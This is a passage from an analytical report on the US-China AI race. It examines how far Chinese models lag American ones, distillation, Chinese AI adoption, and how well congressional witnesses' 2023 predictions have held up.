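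This made the American lead larger than it looked in the spring of 2026, but it affected the time lag less. K3 was far behind Mythos Preview, and its closest match was still GPT-5.3-Codex from February. The lag grows only if OpenAI also held that model back for longer than Moonshot held back K3. American companies may well wait longer because they test more thoroughly for safety, which scaling01 thought could add about a month.

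Chinese companies have been quick to publish their best work. Xi Jinping committed China's AI industry to open source the week K3 was released, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*. This makes it less likely that Chinese companies are hiding many models, though it does not rule this out.

Unreleased models matter more for predictions. Scaling01 extended the trend lines and expected a Chinese model to reach Mythos Preview's level around 7 March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a range of nine to 14 months. Mythos Preview had no official score on Epoch's index, so scaling01 converted one from Anthropic's own version of the index, but the forecast is specific enough to check.

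### Training on American models' answers

Another argument is that Chinese labs have kept their lag short partly by using American models to train their own. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, which can be much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers from scratch. A developer can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's attempts.

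According to scaling01, Anthropic has said several times that it traced large-scale distillation of its models to Chinese labs, but nobody outside knows how much it helped. Mowshowitz called K3 "somewhat distilled". DeepSeek gave a more innocent account of its own earlier models, attributing the OpenAI answers in V3's training data to ordinary web pages. Its trial on an older Alibaba model is also decent evidence against the claim that R1 merely copied o1. Neither point shows what other companies did later.

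K3's uneven results are some evidence of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the poor hacking scores. American companies block requests for working attacks, so a rival would find few such answers to learn from, while anyone can ask their models for thousands of web pages. But Moonshot may instead have put more effort into web pages because customers pay for them, which would produce the same pattern.

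The timing is also inconclusive. Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, and scaling01 considered whether large-scale distillation began then. scaling01 admitted that this was not a particularly good estimate, since the two Chinese labs in question were the fastest-growing and might just have been lucky.

Distillation does not make a Chinese model less capable, so it is no reason to add months to the measured lag. But it does affect how long the lag can stay short. If Chinese labs rely heavily on the outputs of American models, blocking their access should set them back within a model generation or two. If they keep pace without it, distillation was probably a minor help.

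### Following is easier than leading

A follower has an advantage even without copying any answers, because it knows which methods and products are worth the money. Jeffrey Ding made this argument in 2023, comparing the follower to a cyclist in the leaders' slipstream. If he is right, Chinese models should get close to American ones and then stay slightly behind.

Epoch's index fits this argument well. Chinese models have repeatedly come within a few months of the frontier but have not led it, and scaling01's trend lines never cross. The Artificial Analysis index fits less well, because its trend lines show China overtaking the United States in late 2027. That forecast depends on Chinese labs continuing to improve faster even after they have no one left to follow, which contradicts the argument. But K3's first place in front-end coding shows that a follower can overtake in at least one field.

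Several Chinese experts hold a version of Ding's view. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind since. Most measurements show a longer current gap than that. Yu Xiaohui, former president of a Chinese government research academy, considered Chinese models broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning, tool use and original innovation. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, wanted China to make more breakthroughs of its own instead of improving on existing approaches.

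Followers would find it harder to keep up if American companies hid their methods, but secrecy did not protect OpenAI's lead with o1-preview for long.

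## Was China slow to put AI to use, as witnesses said?

Ding told senators in 2023 that China was slow to spread new technology through its economy, and the figures he had at the time supported him. Evidence from 2024 to 2026 is mixed. Surveys put China well ahead of the United States, level with it or well behind, depending on what they count. Chinese models have spread quickly abroad, but that does not show how well Chinese firms use AI at home.

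People who quote "years, not months" usually leave out Ding's argument about adoption.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Ding distinguished a country's innovation capacity (its ability to produce advances that are new to the world) from its diffusion capacity (its ability to spread them through the economy). The two often go together, because the inventing country has a head start and know-how that foreigners find hard to absorb. A country that is good at inventing but poor at adopting has what Ding called a "diffusion deficit". Anyone who judges such a country by its best laboratories will expect too much of its economy. Ding thought many analysts had made this mistake about the Soviet Union and were repeating it with China.

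He gave electricity as an example in an interview with the South China Morning Post, partly reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026). The Soviet Union was a leader in inventing electrical technology, but by 1970 the United States had spread it most widely. Even in the United States, productivity rose only four decades after the first dynamo, because engineers first had to develop other technologies such as steam turbines.

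To measure China's deficit, Ding used the 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on many indicators. He counted some, such as the quality of a country's top three universities, as signs of innovation, and others, such as links between universities and businesses, as signs of diffusion. He then averaged each country's ranks within each group, so a lower average is better.

| Measure | Data from | China | United States |
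|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank, innovation indicators | 2020 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average rank, diffusion indicators | 2020 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| Rank for access to and use of digital technology | 2017 | 83rd | 16th |
| Firms' adoption of cloud computing | 2018 | Less than half the US rate | Over 85% |
| Universities that met Ding's standard for AI education | 2020–21 | 29 | 159 |

China's average rank was almost level with that of the United States on innovation but 20 places behind on diffusion. Both countries ranked lower on diffusion than on innovation, the United States by 15 places and China by 33. The method is rough because averaging ranks gives every indicator equal weight and hides how far apart the countries are, and because Ding himself chose which indicators went in which group.

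A university met his standard for AI education if at least one of its researchers had published a paper at a leading AI conference. This measures teaching only indirectly, since a university could train thousands of competent engineers without publishing there. Still, the American lead was more than five to one, so a slightly different standard would probably not have reversed it.

The more serious problem is that every figure in the table predates ChatGPT. Ding used older technologies to predict how AI would spread, which is reasonable for cloud computing, because many firms get AI through the cloud. He had only "preliminary research" on language models themselves, and it suggested that Chinese developers had not made them cheap enough for small and medium-sized businesses.

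One of Ding's examples, industrial robots, is now out of date. He listed them among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt, but by 2024 China had about 2,027,000 factory robots and the United States about 394,000, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis from CSIS, the think tank where Gregory Allen worked when he testified. China has more than four times as many people, but it still has slightly more robots per person. CSIS still described China's adoption of cloud computing as relatively low.

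### The case that China was good at applications

Hannas and Chang told Schumer's forum that China "doesn't need to be at the cutting edge to win". They based this on China's skill at building applications, but their only example was Kai-Fu Lee's Yi, which is a model rather than an application. Yi is evidence that a Chinese company could adapt foreign research quickly, but it doesn't show whether Chinese factories or hospitals were using the result.

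Allen had better evidence, though it was about the government's use of AI. In April 2023 he told the US-China Commission that China had built a vast AI surveillance system in Xinjiang within a few years and extended parts of it to other regions. He called this morally horrifying but a sign that the government could adopt AI quickly. A generation of officials had learned to run large AI programmes, and companies such as SenseTime had gained money and experience.

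He also warned that leading in research does not guarantee leading in military use. The Soviet physicist Petr Ufimtsev did some of the key research behind stealth aircraft in 1962, and no English translation appeared until 1971. Yet the United States fielded stealth aircraft in 1981 and the Soviet Union never did. Allen feared that America would repeat the Soviet failure with AI, whereas Ding thought China resembled the Soviet Union. Both thought invention was not enough, and much of their disagreement came from looking at different users, since Ding was mainly interested in businesses and Allen in the police and the armed forces.

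Allen expected China to move fast because of "leapfrogging". Countries with few landlines went straight to mobile phones, and a military with fewer old systems to protect may likewise find it easier to buy new ones. The Pentagon spends heavily to maintain aircraft carriers and stealth aircraft, and the people who depend on those budgets may resist cheap autonomous replacements.

Allen qualified this claim, noting that images from street cameras are little use for training a missile's guidance system and that public information on Chinese military AI was scarce and sometimes exaggerated. The Chinese military has since reportedly deployed DeepSeek's models, but buying a model is very different from using it well in combat. His warning about military use therefore remains largely untested.

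### Do Chinese businesses use AI more than American ones?

By January 2026 some commentators were arguing the opposite of Ding's claim. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argued that China "may already be years ahead" in deploying AI. CSIS was more sceptical after comparing three surveys, one by the software company SAS and its partner Coleman Parkes, one by the consultancy McKinsey, and one by Microsoft.

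| Survey | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents using AI for work | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

Even the SAS survey, the most favourable to China of the three, found that slightly more American than Chinese organisations had fully implemented the technology. Microsoft's percentages imply about 150 million users in China and 58 million in the United States, so China could have more users in total despite a lower rate of use.

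But the number of AI users in China is very uncertain. A Chinese internet agency counted more than 700 million users of generative AI in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026). That is nearly five times the number Microsoft's estimate implies. Growth is unlikely to explain so large a difference, so the agency and Microsoft probably define a user differently.

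Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend just as much on the definition. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In September 2023, the month Ding testified, 3.7% had used it to produce goods or services, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The figure was about 10% by late 2025. When the bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, the figure jumped to about 18%. By early October 2026 it had reached 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Yet *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI.

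Yicai Global reported that more than 30% of larger Chinese manufacturers had adopted AI by June 2026. In the Census data, 40.7% of American firms with at least 250 employees used AI that autumn, according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. These figures are weak evidence of an American lead because they are hard to compare: the Chinese figure covers only manufacturers, while the American one covers all industries.

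A survey by the consultancy KPMG found the opposite. *China Focus* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reported that 81% of the Chinese companies surveyed had deployed AI agents in their IT departments, compared with 69% worldwide. It also reported that 97.5% of professionals in a separate Chinese survey used AI at least weekly. A recruitment website helped run that survey, so the respondents may well have been more digitally active than most Chinese workers.

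Ding's claim was mainly about smaller businesses, for which there is the least evidence. Willison calculates from the Census data that between 21% and 24% of American firms with fewer than 50 employees use AI. None of these Chinese figures is for small firms alone.

The surveys do support the idea Ding and Allen shared. American companies make the best models, but the United States ranked 21st worldwide for AI use in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft estimated that 33.0% of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

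### What happened when Chinese organisations bought DeepSeek?

Surveys of who uses AI are weak evidence of how much it helps them. Ding addressed that question in mid-2025, after reports that 72 provincial and city governments had fully deployed DeepSeek. In *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, he translated an article by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone that investigated "all-in-one machines", servers sold with DeepSeek already installed. Many state-owned companies and local governments obtained DeepSeek this way.

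Demand had collapsed within months. One salesperson said enquiries had fallen from hundreds a day to little more than ten. Leiphone found only one leading vendor with any repeat business, an order of two machines for a research institute. In large hospitals the machines might not serve enough people at once, and outdated computer systems could prevent small hospitals from using them at all. Many early buyers had wanted to announce that they used DeepSeek, and had not worked out which version would repay its cost.

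This is good evidence that press releases exaggerated adoption. It is weaker evidence about China as a whole, because it comes from people who sell one product, and firms can also use DeepSeek through an app or a cloud service. But a year later, almost half of 205 executives surveyed in China still said that returns on AI were below expectations, according to Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms' Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026).

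The government has made AI adoption a national goal. Its "AI Plus" plan, announced in August 2025, aims for 70% "penetration" of AI agents by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, according to Digital Watch's *China’s AI+ Economy* (2026). The Chinese academic Gong Ke pointed out at Davos that the plan mentions neither chips nor artificial general intelligence, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*.

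Such targets may change what firms do. Local governments turn them into mandates and funding, according to research summarised by Harvard D3. The city of Liuzhou, for example, invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to bring its machines into local car factories' supply chains. But targets also give officials a reason to buy AI for show, which Ding thought had happened with DeepSeek.

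Ding still holds the theory but has become more worried about the United States. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he argued that Americans were preparing for a sprint to a single breakthrough when the real contest was a "diffusion marathon". According to *China vs. USA*, he told the South China Morning Post that the Trump administration had done far more to damage America's ability to spread AI than to help it.

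### Chinese models abroad

Foreign use of Chinese models has grown. In September 2025 CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January, to almost 11 times their earlier level. In the same announcement, CAISI described DeepSeek as behind American models in adoption. Both can be true because R1 came out that January, so the count started low. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because one company can download a model many times and people who use DeepSeek's website never download it.

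DeepSeek is free and openly licensed, and Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* found that its use was strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, and growing fast in Africa. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese models passed American ones in weekly use in early March 2026, according to *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* (Yang, 2026). By July the top six models there were all Chinese. But OpenRouter's figures leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly or buys access from OpenAI, so they reflect the choices of developers who compare models more than the whole market.

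Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, treated success abroad and adoption at home as separate contests in Senate testimony in December 2025. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), he argued that the country whose AI others adopt will gain influence over how the technology develops. The distinction is sound, although Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. If a firm in Kenya runs DeepSeek, any gain in productivity goes to Kenya. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, so a Chinese model is helping raise American adoption, as CSIS noted.

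### Do free models remove the obstacle?

Free models remove one of the obstacles Ding described, which makes that part of his argument much weaker. In 2023, Chinese firms could not use ChatGPT, and he thought small businesses could not afford the domestic alternatives. Those businesses can now download a good Chinese model for free or rent one cheaply.

Most of his evidence, however, concerned skills, cloud computing and links between universities and industry. A business with a free model still has to pay for chips to run it, organise its data and find staff who can connect the model to its other software. A free model does not replace the outdated computer systems that Leiphone described in small hospitals, either. Free models also give China little advantage over the United States, because American firms can download them too.

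Hannas and Chang could reply that cheap models lower the cost of failed attempts. A small manufacturer that can afford five attempts may eventually learn what works, and China has many small manufacturers. If so, their use of AI should start to rise within a few years. A Chinese survey broken down by firm size, like the American one, would show whether it does.

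## Which claims held up, and how did witnesses revise them?

Most of what witnesses told Congress in 2023 about AI at the time was roughly right. But they rarely said how long it would stay true, and some of their claims were too vague to test. After DeepSeek released R1, one witness admitted to Congress that China's speed had stunned him. Others simply described a smaller U.S. lead than experts had before, and in April 2026 one gave a figure in months and cited a source.

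### How can anyone score a vague claim?

People can agree on a phrase but mean very different things by it. In 1951 the CIA analyst Sherman Kent and his colleagues warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. When Kent later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Words like "years", "tenuous" and "at scale" leave similar room for disagreement.

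A fair scorer first separates what a witness said about the present from what the witness predicted, because one can be right and the other wrong. The scorer then chooses a measure, a threshold and a date, and gives a verdict. Next, the scorer tries another reading that the witness could reasonably have meant, and should report both readings if the verdict reverses. A claim is too vague to score if the witness could have taken almost any outcome as confirmation.

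Professional forecasters avoid much of this trouble by giving a probability for a dated event. A common way to grade them is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. Suppose a witness in September 2023 had given an 80% chance that no Chinese model would match GPT-4 within a year. DeepSeek-V2 matched it in under eight months, so the witness would have scored 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast scores. If the same witness had given a 90% chance that the best public model in December 2026 would be American, the score would have been 0.01. None of the claims below came with a probability, so the verdicts on them are cruder.

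Knowing the outcome also makes it harder to score the claims fairly. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the chances they had given to events that had happened.

Writing about DeepSeek has similar problems. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI*, a forum post, lists bad predictions, such as one that there was "no appreciable risk" from non-Western countries. The list is a useful reminder, but anyone who looks for failed predictions after the event will find some, even if most predictions were good. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, wrote that Americans had thought they had a two-year lead, which now seemed more like three to six months. That does not show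 the original estimate was wrong, because Chinese developers may have narrowed a real two-year lead.

### "Years, not months"

Ding used the present tense when he told senators that China "trails years, not months" behind in language models, so the natural test is the lag on the day he testified. The threshold is harder to choose, because "years" literally means at least 24 months, but people also say "years, not months" to mean that years is the better unit, in which case any lag over 12 months might count.

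| Lag on Epoch AI's index | Length | More than 12 months? | 24 months or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese model in the data when Ding testified | 20–21 months | Yes | No |
| Time Chinese developers took to match GPT-4 | 14 months | Yes | No |
| Average for 2023–2025 | 7 months | No | No |
| Time Chinese developers took to match o1-preview | 4 months | No | No |

Ding's claim fails in every row if the threshold is 24 months. If the threshold is 12 months, the claim matches only the longest of the lags that Epoch AI measured between 2023 and 2025, which was the lag behind GPT-4. But Epoch's data for that comparison starts too late to show a long lag in September 2023, so the longer comparison in the top row is the fairest test of what Ding said. There, the claim holds at 12 months, and the lag falls short of 24 months by much less than the margin of error.

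The best defence of the phrase is that it was a description of 2023, not a forecast. As a description, it was a slight exaggeration at worst. R1 could not refute it, because a model released in January 2025 doesn't show how good Chinese models were 16 months earlier.

This defence is sound, but the testimony could still have misled senators. Ding used the description to support advice about future laws, and a senator who read it alongside his prediction that the American lead "should endure" could easily have concluded that the lead would still be years long in 2025. Ding did not say that, but he also did not warn senators that a lag of that length could shrink to a few months before they had time to pass a law.

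### Has the American lead endured?

Ding's prediction has held for frontier models. More than three years later, the strongest public models are still American. Chinese models have come first on some narrower measures, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 did in Arena's front-end coding ranking, but not in overall capability.

The verdict changes if Ding meant that the lead would stay about the same length, because it has shrunk from about 20 months to between four and eight. He set no minimum length, so even a one-week lead would technically satisfy his prediction. He also set no end date, so the prediction could be proven wrong but never conclusively confirmed.

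Hannas and Chang, who disagreed with Ding about how safe the lead was, called it "tenuous" that December. They may have meant that the lead was short or that America could easily lose it. If they meant it was short, they were early, but right by the time of R1. If they meant it was easy to lose, the evidence so far is against them, though a country can hold a fragile lead for years. The claim is too vague to score because nearly any result could have fit it.

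### Scoring the other claims

The table applies the same procedure to the main claims from 2023. The last column gives the reading most likely to change the verdict.

| Claim | Test | Verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China trails by "years, not months" (Ding, September) | A lag of more than 12 months on that day | Held | A threshold of 24 months |
| The American lead "should endure" (Ding, September) | The best public model is American in December 2026 | Held so far | Requiring a lead of similar length |
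| The lead is "tenuous" (Hannas and Chang, December) | No test the speakers would have had to accept | Too vague | Defining it as a lag under six months by 2025, which would make it right |
| "The rapid follower is following rapidly" (Hannas and Chang, December) | Time taken to match each leading American model | Held | Nothing obvious |
| The United States can "meaningfully constrain" China's access to advanced chips (Kitchen, July) | Whether Chinese labs could still legally buy chips nearly as good for training | Failed at the time | Using any date after the October 2023 rules |
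| Evasion of the controls is "significant and growing" (Allen, April) | Later estimates of chip smuggling | Held as a warning | Requiring evidence of large-scale smuggling by April 2023 |
| No evidence that China can make 7-nanometre chips "at scale" (Raimondo, September) | No agreed meaning of "scale" | Too vague | Comparing output with Nvidia's or with Chinese demand |
| China is slow to adopt new technology (Ding, September) | Older figures for cloud computing and similar technologies; surveys for AI | Held for the older technologies; unsettled for AI | Choosing a different survey |

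Allen's later testimony weakens his 2023 claim a little. In April 2025 he told a House subcommittee that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023. Industry sources had told him that large operations were under way by early 2024. So in April 2023 he was right about where evasion was heading but may have overstated how far it had gone, at least for Nvidia's chips. He may also have had other kinds of evasion in mind.

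Some people made the stronger claim that evasion had completely undone the controls. Benjamin Jensen, a colleague of Allen's at CSIS, told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that the controls had "utterly been futile up to this point", according to the House transcript. That claim does not hold up, because Chinese labs were still short of chips in late 2026, even though smuggled chips may have made up about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025.

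Raimondo's claim about scale is hard to judge because Chinese output can be large by one standard and very small by another. According to Allen, SMIC had been making 7-nanometre chips since July 2021, more than two years before she testified. His sources said SMIC expected to process 50,000 wafers (silicon discs that are each cut into many chips) a month by the end of 2025. That would be enough for millions of Huawei's 910C processors a year if SMIC made nothing else, which he thought unlikely.

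The market figures are also mixed. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified in April 2026 that Chinese companies had made 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025 (Chan (2026)). Before 2023, Nvidia alone had held at least 90% of that market. But American rules had kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, so the Chinese share partly reflects a lack of competition. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei still produces only about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia. In December 2025, Chhabra still told senators that China was "struggling" to make such chips at scale.

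Eight verdicts are too few to say whether experts in general underestimated China. Five of the claims come from Ding's testimony or Hannas and Chang's statement, though Congress heard from many other witnesses, and people remember all eight partly because someone later quoted or disputed them. Epoch's index did not exist in 2023, so the witnesses could not have agreed to it as a test, and anyone who sets a threshold now knows which side of it the results fall on. A verdict that stays the same under several reasonable thresholds, such as the one on the "rapid follower" claim, therefore deserves more trust than one that depends on choosing 12 months over 24.

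### What did witnesses say after DeepSeek?

On 8 April 2025 a House Science subcommittee held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told members he was "as stunned as all of you" by how fast China had caught up (Thierer (2025)). He corrected himself more openly than most witnesses do, reminding members that ten months earlier he had told another committee that American developers were "firmly in the driver's seat".

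But Thierer's new view went too far in the other direction. Under the heading "China Has Caught Up", he pointed out that Alibaba and Tencent had announced models that beat R1 within two months of its release. That was evidence of fast progress, but a model could beat R1 without matching the best American model. R1 had not quite reached the level of OpenAI's o1, and no Chinese model did on Epoch's index until that summer.

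Allen gave the same subcommittee a much more precise estimate. He said DeepSeek's January models were "comparable to the best American models available in the summer of 2024", which implies a lag of roughly five to seven months. That estimate was about right for V3, which scores slightly above the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch's index. It overstated the lag for R1, which scores higher than o1-preview, a model OpenAI did not release until September 2024.

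A month before the hearing, CSIS called it "unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two" for America, according to Lim (2025), in *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S*. The forecast is useful because a three-year lead would clearly refute it. None of the lags that Epoch AI has measured since then comes close to three years.

Allen also expanded on his 2023 statement that export controls should "in theory" hamper China. Former officials told him that the government knew by December 2022 that sales of Nvidia's H800 would undermine the rules, but it did not ban the chip until October 2023. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities*, he described the usual result of arguments between agencies as an "attack without the surprise". For example, officials signalled in July 2024 that they would restrict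 high-bandwidth memory but did not do so until December, which gave Huawei time to stockpile several years' supply.

According to CyberScoop, some experts who had expected the controls to secure American dominance were revisiting their views, but Allen did not conclude that the policy had failed. He asked where China's industry might be if American policy had been different. That is the right question, but asking it does not show that the controls worked.

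Witnesses at the hearing also warned members not to dismiss China's gains as "mere imitation", according to *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. Jensen said nearly the opposite the next month, calling DeepSeek's work "intellectual looting" of American models.

### Did Ding or Toner correct the record?

Helen Toner, who had written "years, not months" with Ding and Jenny Xiao, testified beside Jensen on 7 May 2025. Representative Hank Johnson asked whether fear of losing to China was a good reason not to regulate AI. According to the House transcript, Toner said no, as she had in 2023, but she now called China's AI industry "certainly competitive with the U.S." She did not, however, expect it to overtake America and "run far away" any time soon.

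This is a revision in substance, since few people would call a country "competitive" if they thought it was still years behind. But Toner did not present it as a revision when she answered Johnson, and the new wording is even harder to test than the old. She ruled out only that China would overtake the United States and "run far away", so China could overtake it by a small margin without proving her wrong.

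Her reasons also shifted. The 2023 article treated chips as one of several Chinese weaknesses, alongside censorship and reliance on foreign research. In 2025 she told Johnson that access to computing power was America's biggest advantage, and that the export controls had been, or at least showed signs of being, "a huge success". Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* reported that the chairman, Darrell Issa, seemed to side more with her than with Jensen.

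Ding, Toner and Xiao do not appear to have publicly retracted "years, not months". As of March 2026, Ding's own list of his testimony showed nothing after the September 2023 hearing, so he may not have had another chance to revise the claim before Congress. They arguably had nothing to retract, because the phrase was a fair description when they wrote it. They could still help readers by adding a date and a current estimate, because people keep quoting the phrase without either.

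Other witnesses at the May hearing were no more precise than those of 2023. John Villasenor, who testified in a personal capacity, called America "the clear global leader in AI", almost exactly as Jason Matheny had two years earlier. Nicholas Andersen, a former government cybersecurity official, thought the country had two to five years to close "the most dangerous gaps" in its security. After that, he said, it risked losing its edge, "possibly for good". Although he gave a deadline, he described only a risk and a possibility, so no outcome could prove him wrong.

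When the House committee on competition with China met on 25 June, none of the three witnesses said in their opening statements how far ahead America was (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, called China a "fast follower" whose system "feeds on outside innovation". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that America could win the race, and that developers might build extremely powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027.

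### Numbers for chips, then for models

Witnesses began giving numbers for chips before they gave them for models. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who testified with Clark, cited an estimate that smugglers had brought 100,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. That December, Chhabra said that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's, and that factories likely made about 100 times as many of them.

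These numbers show how much the experts disagree. If both of Chhabra's figures apply to the same chips, America had about 400 times as much new computing power as China. The estimates that Feith cited to the Senate in June 2026 imply a ratio of about 43 to 111, and Epoch's comparison of Huawei with Nvidia implies about 25. The estimates cover different companies and periods, which explains some of the difference. They all support the claim that China has far less computing power, but a legislator should not rely on any one ratio.

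Some speakers revised their claims without making them more precise. In November 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China was "going to win the AI race", then revised this to say it was "nanoseconds behind". A witness quoted both remarks to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026 and replied that America had a "large—and growing" advantage in computing, in testimony published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026). Huang was presumably joking about nanoseconds. He and the witness could both be right, because he was talking about the race in general and the witness was talking about chips.

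On 16 April 2026 Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, gave the House committee on China a checkable estimate of how far Chinese models lagged. He wrote that China's frontier capabilities were "generally considered to be about seven months behind America's" (Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). He cited Epoch AI's average and included a chart of its index, but he left out the range of four to 14 months, which would have shown members how much the lag had varied. The estimate held up well, since Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days after the hearing, was five to eight months behind.

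Mahmood then drew a weaker conclusion from the same chart: independent research would be very unlikely to keep Chinese models so consistently a few months behind, whereas training on the outputs of American models would do so naturally. But the lag has varied between four and 14 months, which is not especially consistent, and a lab that closely followed published research would also tend to stay slightly behind. Mahmood acknowledged that it was hard to estimate how much such copying had sped up Chinese AI. At the same hearing, Chan called the copying serious but said it did not fully explain China's progress, because Chinese labs had also published real innovations.

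Chan put the lag at "several months or more", which is vaguer than Mahmood's figure but consistent with it. He was also more careful than most about the effects of the controls, saying they had slowed Chinese AI in the near term by making large amounts of computing power harder to get, but might speed up China's own chip industry in the longer term. His claim that the controls had slowed AI development is harder to prove than Kitchen's 2023 claim, which was only that they limited China's access to chips.

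Even a claim with a number and a source can change when other people repeat it. Mahmood had written that China was about seven months behind. A month after the hearing, the Washington Examiner opinion article *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) reported him as saying that "it used to be the case." The article also cited Stanford's figure of 2.7% as evidence that the gap had nearly closed, although that figure compares users' ratings and does not measure time.
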